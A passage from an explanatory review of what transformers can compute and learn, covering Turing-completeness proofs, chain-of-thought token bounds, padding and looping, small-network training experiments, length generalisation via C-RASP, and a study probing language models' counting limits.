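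Matching cell numbers is difficult. Attention computes averages, so position *i* gets the cell number divided by *i*, and the same cell gives different values at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. Cell 3 appears as the pair (0.3, 0.1) at position 10 and as (0.15, 0.05) at position 20. Both pairs point in the direction of (3, 1), so rescaling them to length 1 makes them equal. The dot product of two rescaled pairs is 1 only if the cell numbers match.

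This match needs precise arithmetic. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, the product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, a difference that takes about 41 binary digits to resolve. Hard attention can still pick the larger score, but softmax would need enormous scores to separate the two cells. The construction also assumes that each layer can normalise a selected part of a vector and that a position cannot attend to itself.

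Other constructions need less precision. Zhou and Lu (2026) report in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that hard-attention networks are Turing-complete even with constant precision if each head looks back a fixed distance that depends on how much tape the simulated machine uses.

### Turing completeness with softmax

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) simulate a counter machine, so they don't have to search for a tape cell. A counter machine has a fixed number of counters and can only add to them, subtract from them and test them against zero, but it can compute everything that a Turing machine can.

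Each written token records the operation the machine has just performed. To get a counter's current value, multiply each operation's effect by the number of times the operation appears in the text, and add the results to the starting value. Softmax attention can compare such counts without singling out one position. For parity, one counter starts at the number of 1s, and each token subtracts 2. If there are four 1s, the counter reaches 0 after two subtractions and the network accepts, whereas if there are five, the counter goes from 1 to −1 and the network rejects.

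Counts don't preserve the order of the input, so this method cannot recognise palindromes, for example. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a special relative positional encoding and a preparatory phase. For each letter of the alphabet, the network writes dummy tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes where that letter occurs in the input. An input of 50 characters requires a text of at least 2⁵¹ tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The theorem establishes what is possible with unlimited text, but the method needs too many tokens to be practical.

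The proof also multiplies attention scores by log *n* and allows feed-forward units whose output jumps from 0 to 1. Without suitable assumptions about positions and precision, unlimited intermediate tokens may add almost nothing. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read the input with an encoder and write with a decoder, using softmax, fixed floating-point precision and no positional encodings. These models can recognise whether an input contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. If they never stop writing, their output eventually becomes a repeating cycle of distinct tokens.

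### How many tokens a task needs

The procedures above give a sufficient number of tokens. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove how many are necessary if each head attends to a single position. Their proof extends Hahn's argument about parity:

1. Fix some of the input bits so that every vector computed from the input depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits. The number *c* does not grow with the input.
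2. A written token depends on *H* heads in each of *L* layers, and each head attends to one position. Fixing at most *cHL* more input bits therefore determines the token.
3. Repeat this for all *T* tokens, which fixes at most *cHLT* more bits.

If the number of intermediate tokens, *T*, grows more slowly than the number of input bits, some bits can still vary after the whole chain and the answer are determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer, so the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits.

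The same method applies to three other tasks. The table gives growth rates for the worst inputs.

| Task | Tokens needed | Tokens in the best procedure given |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N*, writing the running parity |
| Multiplying two *N*-bit numbers | *N*, even for one middle digit | *N* log *N*, using a Fourier transform |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N*, listing the lower half in order |
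| Finding whether a path connects two of *V* points through *E* directed links | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V*, searching outwards from one point |

To recognize a regular language, a hard-attention network needs either no intermediate tokens or a number proportional to the input length, depending on the language. The five-cup task requires the proportional number.

A bound on how fast chain length must grow with input length still allows chains to be shorter by a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits while writing only every *k*-th running result. This worked for *k* up to about 3, so each pass could handle about three bits.

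These minimums do not apply to softmax attention. The four-layer network by Kozachinskiy and colleagues computes parity without writing intermediate tokens, and the wide networks that can represent multiplication in a single pass also do so without them. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another type of attention allows much shorter chains that can still be learned.

The time argument for P gives a weaker minimum on the number of tokens, but one that also covers softmax, as long as precision grows no faster than log(*n* + *t*). If a problem requires far more than *n*² time, the number of tokens must be at least about the square root of that time. Deciding who wins from a given chess position on an *n* × *n* board, without the fifty-move rule, provably takes exponential time, so it also takes exponentially many tokens.

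### Blank tokens and repeated layers

A model can also process extra tokens that carry no information, such as a row of dots. Each one adds a position where the network can compute, but its content is known in advance, so it cannot carry a computed result back to the first layer. The extra computation happens in parallel, and the number of successive steps stays at *L*, the number of layers.

Blank tokens can still be useful as space for parallel computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) explains that *nᵏ* blank tokens can represent every choice of *k* items from an input of *n* items. To find three numbers among 100 that add up to a multiple of *M*, a network could use a million blanks and check one triple at each. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned to solve such tasks perfectly with blanks but failed without them.

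*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers given a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds for both softmax and averaging hard attention if precision grows at least as fast as log *n* and a simple program can construct the network for each input length. With constant precision, the transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0, if each position has enough coordinates to store its own index. In both cases, further width does not expand the set of problems they can solve.

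Blank tokens such as dots are therefore a poor substitute for written results. Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention network needs more than polynomially many dots to compute parity, but only *N* running results. In their training experiments with softmax attention, dots also helped much less than running results.

Repeating layers adds successive steps without writing out intermediate tokens. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it gains depth but no new weights. Svete and colleagues prove that a looped transformer with log *n* repeats, a polynomial number of blanks and precision proportional to log *n* can simulate every polynomial-size threshold circuit whose depth grows like log *n*. These circuits cover all of NC1, which includes the five-cup task.

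*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that, assuming standard conjectures, repeating layers a logarithmic number of times is more powerful than writing the same number of tokens. This is because each repeat passes on the full vectors at every position, while a written token passes on only a single choice from the vocabulary.

Looping and writing can also be combined. Zhou and Lu construct a network that performs several steps of a simulated machine inside each pass and writes only the last result. With eight repeats, a simulation that took 1,000 tokens would take about 125. Their proof assumes that the network starts with the necessary intermediate values in memory, and it does not count the computation needed to produce them. Still, it shows that the length of a written chain need not measure how much successive computation a model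 performs.

### Token budgets and failed tests

The TC0 bound may be relevant when a model that must answer immediately fails to compose 10,000 permutations, but it gives no reason to expect failure if the model can write 10,000 intermediate tokens first. A test report therefore has to state how many tokens the model could write, including any reasoning hidden from users.

If a task provably needs *T* tokens, every model covered by the proof must fail on some inputs when it is allowed fewer. Such a failure does not show that the model is incapable of the task with a larger budget. The minimum is often easiest to calculate from the length of the required answer, as in the Tower of Hanoi tests discussed later. The minimums from Amiri and colleagues are harder to apply because their proofs leave the constant unspecified and assume hard attention.

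Known procedures are more useful for deciding how many tokens to allow. In the five-cup task, writing the arrangement after each permutation takes one token per permutation, plus any tokens used for formatting. The input and the written tokens share the context, so a model with a context of 1 million tokens could follow this procedure for at most about 500,000 permutations.

Even with a sufficient budget, a trained model may not follow the procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their constructions do not show that transformers can learn to use intermediate tokens effectively. A model that has learned the right procedure can also make occasional mistakes, and in a long chain these matter a great deal. Suppose a model updates the running parity correctly with probability 1 − ε at each step, and its errors are independent. The final answer is right if the number of errors is even, which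 has probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2\varepsilon)^n}{2}.$$

For 1,000 bits and 99.9% accuracy per step, this is about 57%, so the model would score barely above chance despite getting almost every step right. At 99.99% per step, it would score about 91%.

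## Training experiments: solutions that exist but are not learned

Theorists who prove that a transformer can do a task usually choose its weights by hand. Real networks get their weights from training, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly to reduce errors on a batch of examples. To test whether training finds the theorists' solutions, researchers train small transformers from scratch on a single task. They vary the width, depth, amount of data or input length, and check whether failure begins at the limit a theorem predicts.

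If a network succeeds, a network of that size can represent and learn the task, at least for inputs like those in the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different training method might have worked.

### Counting with more tokens than dimensions

Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with widths of 16, 32 and 64 to count tokens in random sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens. The vocabulary ranged from 16 to 512 tokens. They trained each network on about 1.5 million sequences and averaged the results over five random starts.

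The histogram method needs a width *d* at least as large as the vocabulary *m*. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp drop in performance at *d* = *m* in their abstract and conclusion, but their detailed results show a gradual decline. Errors rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, and more slowly in wider networks. The errors became as large as those from always guessing the average count only when the vocabulary was well above the width.

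The mathematics also suggests a gradual decline, because interference between tokens starts small and grows as more tokens share the same dimensions. In 64 dimensions, 65 tokens can be represented by unit vectors such that no two have a dot product above 1/64 in absolute value. With 128 tokens, the lowest possible limit is about 0.09.

The error measure may account for part of the rise. Yehudai and colleagues divide each error by the expected count, *n*/*m*, so that small and large vocabularies are comparable. For 100 tokens, a constant error of 0.1 would then score 0.016 with a vocabulary of 16 and 0.51 with a vocabulary of 512. (Their appendix divides by *n*/*m* + 1 instead, which would still make the score rise sixfold.)

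Adding layers and heads reduced the errors and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A representational limit is probably not the cause, because the method of sharing attention among matching tokens works when *d* is below *m*. For sequences of 200 tokens, this method needs a feed-forward network with only about 14 linear pieces.

Training failed most clearly on the harder task of finding the highest count. Networks with three layers and three heads barely beat guessing on sequences of 50 tokens, even with a vocabulary of 16. Their width was 64, four times the vocabulary size, and two layers are enough to represent the task when the width *d* equals the vocabulary size *m*. Suitable weights therefore existed, but training did not find them in 3,000 steps.

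Yehudai and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 400. Errors rose sharply once the sequences exceeded 50 tokens. The researchers conclude that the networks had not learned a general counting method, but the errors may have a simpler explanation. According to the paper's appendix, the networks learned a separate vector for each position. Unless training shifted some examples to later positions, the vectors for positions 51 to 400 would have kept their random starting values.

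The same problem affected tokens missing from training. When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the learned token vectors with fixed random ones, the networks could count tokens they had never seen.

Small changes to the architecture can matter as much as size. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to count the coloured cells in grids of up to 6 × 6. It got about a third of the 6 × 6 grids right. A version without softmax and layer normalisation got all of them right, and all of the 100 × 100 grids too. This fits Shaffy and colleagues' result that counting with raw attention scores does not require longer vectors as the text grows.

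Ouellette and colleagues conclude that standard transformers cannot learn to count in a way that generalises. Their experiments don't establish this, because they tested only one layer and the successful version also had a simpler feed-forward network.

### Critical widths on graph tasks

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers to count the four-node loops in a graph. Each input token listed one node's links to the other nodes. The graphs had 50 to 400 nodes, and the networks had widths of 100 to 800, in steps of 100.

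For each graph size, they looked for the critical width, at which a network could no longer fit its training data even with the best settings they found. They counted a run as a failure if the training loss, a measure of error, stopped falling while still above 0.05. The critical width grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes.

One of the paper's theorems shows that a width proportional to $n^{1.75}$ is enough to count four-node patterns in graphs of *n* nodes. Going from 50 to 400 nodes would multiply that width by 38. The trained networks did better than this construction, since their width grew in proportion to *n*, which is a factor of 8 over the same range.

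The other theorem is about a simpler task, finding pairs of nodes with links in both directions. It requires the product of width, precision, heads and layers to grow at least in proportion to *n*. With two heads and 32-bit numbers, even the narrowest network in the experiment has a product of 6,400, which is 16 times the number of nodes in the largest graph. Unless the theorem's unspecified constant is above 16, the bound excludes none of these networks. The critical widths follow the same trend as the bound, but the networks began to fail on graphs much too small for the bound to explain the failures.

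A separate experiment compared networks with about 100,000 weights each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. All of them learned about equally well to tell whether a graph of 100 nodes is connected. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers can do this for graphs of every size, but the experiment showed no sign that depth limited performance at 100 nodes.

### Questions that chain several facts

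Answering "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" takes two lookups, or hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to answer such questions about invented people without intermediate tokens. The training data contained every individual fact, but the test questions combined facts in ways the transformer had not seen.

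The larger of two datasets had 500 people and 20 kinds of relation, and guessing would give about 1% accuracy. Actual accuracy depended on the number of training questions as follows.

| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | not tested | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | not tested | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | not tested | 100% | 4.0% |
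| 1 million | not tested | not tested | 6.3% |
| 2 million | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The model made almost no progress when trained on a million four-hop questions, but got a perfect score when trained on twice as much data. Someone who had stopped at a million might well have blamed the architecture.

Yao and colleagues describe the growth in required data as exponential. Three chain lengths are weak evidence for an exponential curve, but it is plausible because each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. The share of possible questions sufficient for training fell, however, from 50% for two hops to 25% for three and 12.5% for four. When the first two hops always used the same relations, the network learned four-hop questions from the smallest amount of data. The difficulty therefore came mainly from the number of combinations rather than the length of the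 chain.

The order of the training data also made a large difference. A network that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop examples, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only a little.

To study depth, Yao and colleagues trained shallower networks on the smaller dataset, with amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers.

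| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Longer chains generally needed more layers, although the two-layer network did better on four hops than on three, possibly because it had four times as much training data for four hops. In a 12-layer network that had learned four-hop questions, the researchers replaced parts of the internal vectors to see which layers mattered. The first layer mattered most for the first person in the chain, and the second and third layers mattered most for the next person.

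They also prove a lower bound on depth for *k* hops, assuming that attention does not depend on which person the question starts from:

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}.$$

The bound cannot explain the table. These networks have a width of 768 and 12 heads, so with 32-bit numbers the denominator is about 2.4 million. The theorem also requires *k* to be smaller than the number of people, which is 250 in this dataset, so the bound is at most about a ten-thousandth of a layer. The networks needed three to five layers because of the step-by-step method that training found, and perhaps because of the amount of data.

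### Sharp minima

More data, or data in a better order, can help training find a solution, but some solutions are hard to find because of where they lie among the possible weights. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives this explanation for why transformers struggle to learn parity although they can represent it.

Chiang and Cholak's parity network needs more exact weights as strings get longer. It computes the share of 1s in the string, *k*/*n*, and uses it to find position *k*. Suppose one weight is slightly off and makes this share 0.2% too large. With five 1s, the network still points almost exactly to position 5. With 500 of them, it points to position 501 and gives the wrong answer.

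Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer that computes parity has this weakness. They measure sharpness, which is the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. Let $\Delta_{\rho,n}$ be the sharpness on strings of *n* bits for a change of size ρ, and let $S_n$ be the average sensitivity, or the average number of bits whose flip changes the answer. If the network outputs 1 or −1 and its width is more than 12 times its depth, then

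$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \Delta_{\rho,n}\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{S_n}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

For parity, $S_n=n$, so the right-hand side is close to 1 in a wide network. A network that always output 0, halfway between "even" and "odd", would also have an average squared error of 1. Any change to the weights, however small, therefore makes the network useless on long enough strings. The theorem does not imply the same for majority, because $S_n$ grows only like $\sqrt{n}$ and the ratio shrinks to zero.

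The fragility comes from averaging. Flipping one of *n* bits barely changes an average, so the network needs large weights or a layer normalisation that greatly magnifies small differences. Random changes to the weights tend to destroy this magnification.

The weight settings that let a transformer compute parity lie at sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. A random starting point is very unlikely to be near one. Even if training gets close, the remaining error in the weights causes failures on longer strings.

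Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of parity networks rose steadily with length. Networks trained on majority, the first bit or the average of the bits had sharpness orders of magnitude lower, and it hardly rose with length. Some networks did learn the parity of 25 bits, and their sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to converge, so these measurements don't show how often training found a solution.

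Networks also tended to learn less sensitive functions when more than one function fit the training data. After training on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, they predicted the remaining labels using a function that was less sensitive than the random one.

Writing the running parity as intermediate tokens removes the difficulty, because each step's sensitivity remains constant. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

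Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers encoders as inputs grow longer, and describes the loss landscape rather than how training moves through it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) goes further by proving that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. Functions without such strings are therefore unlearnable for long enough inputs. These functions include parity, but also reporting the first bit, which transformers learn easily at the lengths Hahn and Rofin tested. Like the theorems about representation, a proof that a function is unlearnable may apply only to inputs far longer than any in use.

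### Predicting success on longer inputs

Sensitivity explains why transformers have trouble with parity, but it doesn't explain why transformers trained on short inputs fail on longer ones in some tasks with low sensitivity. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* offers a more general criterion, based on whether a short program in a language called C-RASP can do the task.

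C-RASP programs work mainly by counting. At each position, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". To check whether a string contains "ab", a program can do the following:

1. Mark each "b" whose previous symbol is an "a".
2. Count the marks.
3. Answer yes if the count is at least 1.

A program can refer to positions a fixed distance back, as in step 1, or to a repeating pattern such as every second position, but not to arbitrary positions. Majority has a C-RASP program. Parity doesn't, and neither does the task of telling whether the last symbol other than "e" in a string of a's, b's and e's is a "b". That symbol may be any distance back, and counts treat all earlier positions alike.

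The theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length *n*, the learner takes the transformers that are correct on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and picks one with nearly the lowest penalty for layers, heads, precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*, once *n* is large enough.

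The proof works by elimination. The program guarantees a solution whose penalty stays below a fixed limit at every length, and only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below that limit. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs include all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem does not give the length at which this happens, and it does not prove that tasks without a program must fail. To test whether transformers generalise on tasks with programs and fail on tasks without them, the researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They placed each input at a random offset so that training covered all the position vectors. Of 17 simple formal languages, the transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably don't.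 Whether a task has a C-RASP program also matched the results on eight algorithmic tasks. The researchers chose training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so the lengths from 101 to 150 are the cleaner test.

All of these tasks are in TC0, so the circuit bound could not have separated the successes from the failures.

The criterion needs refinement, though. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss the task of telling whether a string with at most *k* a's has an even number of them. This task has a C-RASP program for every fixed *k*, yet networks fail to generalise when *k* is 50. They also show that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of examples sufficient for generalisation is exponential in the length of the shortest program.

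The program given for limited parity grows in length with *k*, so learning the task could take a number of examples exponential in *k*. The program for checking whether there are more than *k* a's grows only with log *k*, and networks generalised much better on that task. These are upper bounds, so they make the failures less surprising without proving that training must fail. They also suggest that learning depends on how long the program is, as well as on whether one exists.

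### Retrieving to the left and to the right

C-RASP makes predictions about networks trained from scratch on one task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether those predictions also hold for pretrained language models. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on inputs of up to 50 tokens, with five worked examples in each prompt.

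The models had to retrieve the token just after or just before a query token, or copy a string forwards or backwards. By the C-RASP criterion, the two directions of each task are equally hard. Yet every model was better at retrieving the token after the query than the one before it, and better at copying forwards than backwards. This was still true when the prompts contained only examples, with no direction words such as "right" or "left".

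The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task. They trained it on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | C-RASP program | Prompted models, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to a token that occurs once | yes | fairly good to the right, worse to the left | perfect |
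| Retrieve next to the first of several occurrences | yes | poor, worse to the left | perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last of several occurrences | no | poor, worse to the left | accuracy drops |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | yes | good forwards, worse backwards | perfect |
| Copy a string with repeated tokens | no | nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | accuracy drops |

On tasks for which a C-RASP program exists, fine-tuning removed the gap between left and right, with perfect accuracy on longer inputs. On the other tasks, both directions became unreliable on longer inputs. The poor results to the left therefore don't reflect a limit of the architecture. Veitsman and colleagues trace them to the attention heads that retrieve backwards, which are weaker in pretrained models than ordinary induction heads. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened these heads, and disabling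 them destroyed backward copying but left forward copying intact.

The prompted results do not match the criterion. Models were nearly perfect at forward copying with repeated tokens, although no program exists for that task, and poor at retrieving the token next to a first occurrence, although a program does exist. At 50 tokens, what a model was pretrained on may matter more than whether a method would work at every length.

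The predicted weakness did appear on longer texts. When the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text, their errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places. An induction head that matches only one token fails at these points. Veitsman and colleagues analysed only copies of roughly the right length, so their analysis does not measure how often errors occur.

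### From small networks to large ones

If a small network succeeds at a task, a larger one can generally represent a solution too, because it has room for the same calculation. So if two layers can learn to multiply, a lack of layers can't explain why a model with a hundred layers fails. The larger model may still not have learned that calculation.

Failures generalize less well to commercial models, because a network of width 64 trained on 1.5 million sequences differs from them in size, data and training method, any of which could change the result. Greater size does not always help, however. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, versions of GPT-2 with up to 770 million parameters needed about as many training questions as the smallest one. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not reduce that number, and on the smaller dataset it increased the number.

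Comparisons between tasks are probably more informative than the exact point at which a small network fails. We can infer little about a model with 16,384 dimensions from the widths in the counting experiments, but the C-RASP ranking of tasks held for both small networks and fine-tuned GPT-2. However, the theorem covers only models with learned position vectors or none. Most current models use rotary encoding, for which the only evidence is experimental.

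Applying the criterion to a commercial model also requires knowing which inputs are longer than those it was trained on. Developers rarely publish the input lengths used to train a model on a particular task, so when Claude Fable 5 starts to miscount after 317 letters, outsiders can't tell whether 318 exceeds the lengths in its training data. Fine-tuning on inputs of known length avoids this problem, but Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-2, which is far smaller than the models they prompted.

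## Tests of finished models, with measurements of their internal states

Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models, but they can test them on thousands of inputs. If a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can also record the vectors inside the network while it answers. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) used both methods and concluded that all language models are "incapable of basic counting". A later revision, which covers 205 models instead of 126 variants, omits that claim.

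### Stable Counting Capacity

The first version measures what it calls Stable Counting Capacity, roughly the longest row of identical items that a model can count reliably. It finds this length with an adaptive ladder:

1. Start with a length *L* of 32 and draw 16 random lengths within 20% of it, so from 26 to 38.
2. Ask the model to count a row of each length, and average the 16 errors.
3. If the average error is below 5% of *L*, move on to longer rows. Otherwise, try lengths between the longest that passed and the shortest that failed.

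Because the lengths vary, a model can't pass by guessing. Always answering *L* would give an average error of about 10%. But a model that was always off by four would pass at *L* = 100, so the ladder measures approximate counting, while the conclusion is about exact counting. The revised version instead tests each length once, starting from a single item, and marks every answer as right or wrong. The capacity is the length that best divides the results into a mostly correct part and a mostly incorrect part.

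In both versions, models failed suddenly. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted accurately up to its limit and then jumped to answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Across all models, 500 was the most common wrong guess, and about 5% of replies contained no valid single number. In the revision, Dai and Fan scanned ten models repeatedly and found that accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a stretch a tenth as long as the model's capacity.

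Some of the wrong answers preserve most of the count. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost count at 367 letters in one scan, and 32 of its 47 wrong answers beyond that point were exactly 100 too low. When the researchers asked only for the last digit, it was right for 233 of 240 rows of up to 479 letters. A model that had lost the count completely would get the last digit right about a tenth of the time. (Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred somewhere in its reasoning.)

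The counted symbol and the separator also matter. The table shows the capacities of five models for four kinds of row.

| Model | "a", commas | "α", commas | "aa", commas | "a", section signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 370 | 96 | 428 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 293 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 189 | 177 | 171 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 59 | 5 | 18 |
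| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 40 | 122 | 71 |

Two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so only large differences mean much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted almost nine times as far with commas as with section signs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash counted equally far with both. Despite such cases, models mostly kept their ranking from one kind of row to another. Across 16 models and 11 kinds of row, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the kind of row explained 6%.

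For 77 models that Dai and Fan could run with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning. Individual models changed a lot, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 counted to 12 without reasoning and to at least 70 with it, where it began to run out of tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's capacity fell from 382 to 290 with reasoning.

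### Are the models incapable of counting?

Dai and Fan have a serious argument. There is no obvious reason why a model that had learned to add one for every item would stop at 50 or 317, yet every model whose limit they could determine stopped somewhere. Chance does not explain the limits, because repeated scans of nine models near their limits gave nearly the same length each time. Capacity has also grown slowly, from a median of 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

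Counting capacity may also help predict how well models do more useful work. It correlates with the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The correlation remains strong (0.74) after controlling for general capability, but it is based on 24 models, and Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks.

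If "basic counting" means following the rule at any length, these results are good evidence that the tested weights don't do it, at least with these prompts. But rounding prevents any network with fixed precision from counting in a single pass at every length, so failure at some length was certain. Several findings suggest that the architecture isn't what stopped models at 50 or 300 letters.

The limits on width don't apply here, because they concern networks that must be able to count any token from a large vocabulary. A row of a's and commas contains two kinds of token, and counting the a's takes one coordinate. Rounding is not a good explanation either. Even if a network stored the reciprocal of the count in a single 16-bit number, the first two counts to round to the same value would be 190 and 191, far above the median capacity.

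The effect of the separator is also hard to explain as a limit of the architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b counted 48 items when each was "a" and 122 when each was "aa", although its layers, width and precision were the same. According to the first version of the study, models seem to use a learned state that depends on the symbol and separator, rather than one abstract counter.

Changes in training can move the limit too. In Dai and Fan's catalogue, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.1-Terminus have the same number of parameters, but without reasoning they lost count at 30 and 13 letters respectively. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618 without reasoning, while its generally more capable successor, Opus 4.7, counted to 158. The second comparison is weaker because Anthropic doesn't publish its architectures, so the two models may differ in more than training.

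The lack of improvement from reasoning needs a different explanation. Dai and Fan suggest that when all items are identical, a model cannot match a running total to the item it has reached. In theory, it could use position to do this. The parity procedure described earlier writes one token per input bit, so the next bit is always at a fixed distance. A model could count in the same way if each running total took the same number of tokens as an item and its separator. Trained models may not do this reliably.

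The first version concludes that major improvements will require architectural support, such as external memory or recurrence. Dai and Fan did not train any model to count, so they have not tested whether training would be enough.

### The count inside Gemma 3 27B

Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, to find out what happens when a model loses count. The model first miscounted at a row of 27 items. On longer rows it repeatedly answered 60, and on still longer ones, 100.

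They used a technique called probing, which looks for information in a network's internal vectors. They recorded the vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, for rows that it counted correctly. For each of four layers, they then fitted a direction along which the vectors moved steadily as the count rose. If *x* is the vector and *u* the direction, the probe estimates the count as

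$$\hat c=a+b\,(u\cdot x),$$

where *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. The estimate followed the true count closely until the model began to fail, and then the relationship disappeared.

In a second measurement, Dai and Fan compared the score the model gave to the correct number with the scores it gave to the alternatives. The correct number scored much higher for short rows, but the gap shrank near the limit, and beyond it an alternative sometimes scored higher. This suggests that the error did not come from how software picks tokens.

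They concluded that the model has a finite supply of count-like internal states, like fingers used for counting, and that it loses the count once the supply runs out. The probe can't fully establish this, because they fitted its direction only to successful counts. Suppose the vectors move along a circle as the count rises. Their position along one straight direction rises, levels off and then falls, although the angle still gives the exact count. A probe fitted to the rising part would fail at higher counts even though no information had been lost.

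The revised study found a more complicated pattern in six other open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Beyond the point of failure, the estimate from the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count in all six, though in five it rose at 30% to 50% of its previous rate. The estimate from the last layer fell as the count rose. No layer gave the exact count beyond that point, but the early layers still contained some information about it.

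Another problem is that the count and the length of the text rise together in a row of identical items, so a probe may be detecting length instead of count. In the revision, Dai and Fan tested this by mixing the target items with others. They found separate directions for count and length, almost at right angles.

### Activation patching

Probing shows that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace some of the model's internal vectors with vectors from another run and see whether the answer changes.

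Dai and Fan gave Gemma 3 27B a row of 10 items and patched in vectors from rows of 1 to 26 items. When they replaced only the vector at the last position of the prompt, the answer changed only in late layers, around 51 to 53. When they replaced the vectors of the row itself, the effect was strongest around layer 31. Because the rows differed in length, they stretched or compressed each donor row to 10 positions by interpolation. The model therefore seems to build the count across the row in its middle layers and move it to the last position in later layers.

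They also tried to repair failed counts. For rows that were too long, they shifted the vector at the last position along the fitted direction to where the correct count should have been. This did not reliably restore the right answer in 40 trials, so although the count can be read from this direction, the direction alone does not control what the model writes.

In the revised study, shifting the vectors at every item from the middle layers onwards did change the answer in three of the six models. A more drastic patch replaced the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with those from another row and then let the row continue. The expected answer was the total reached by continuing from the other row's count. In 13 to 20 trials per model, gpt-oss-20b gave exactly that answer 77% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 45% and gpt-oss-120b 39%.

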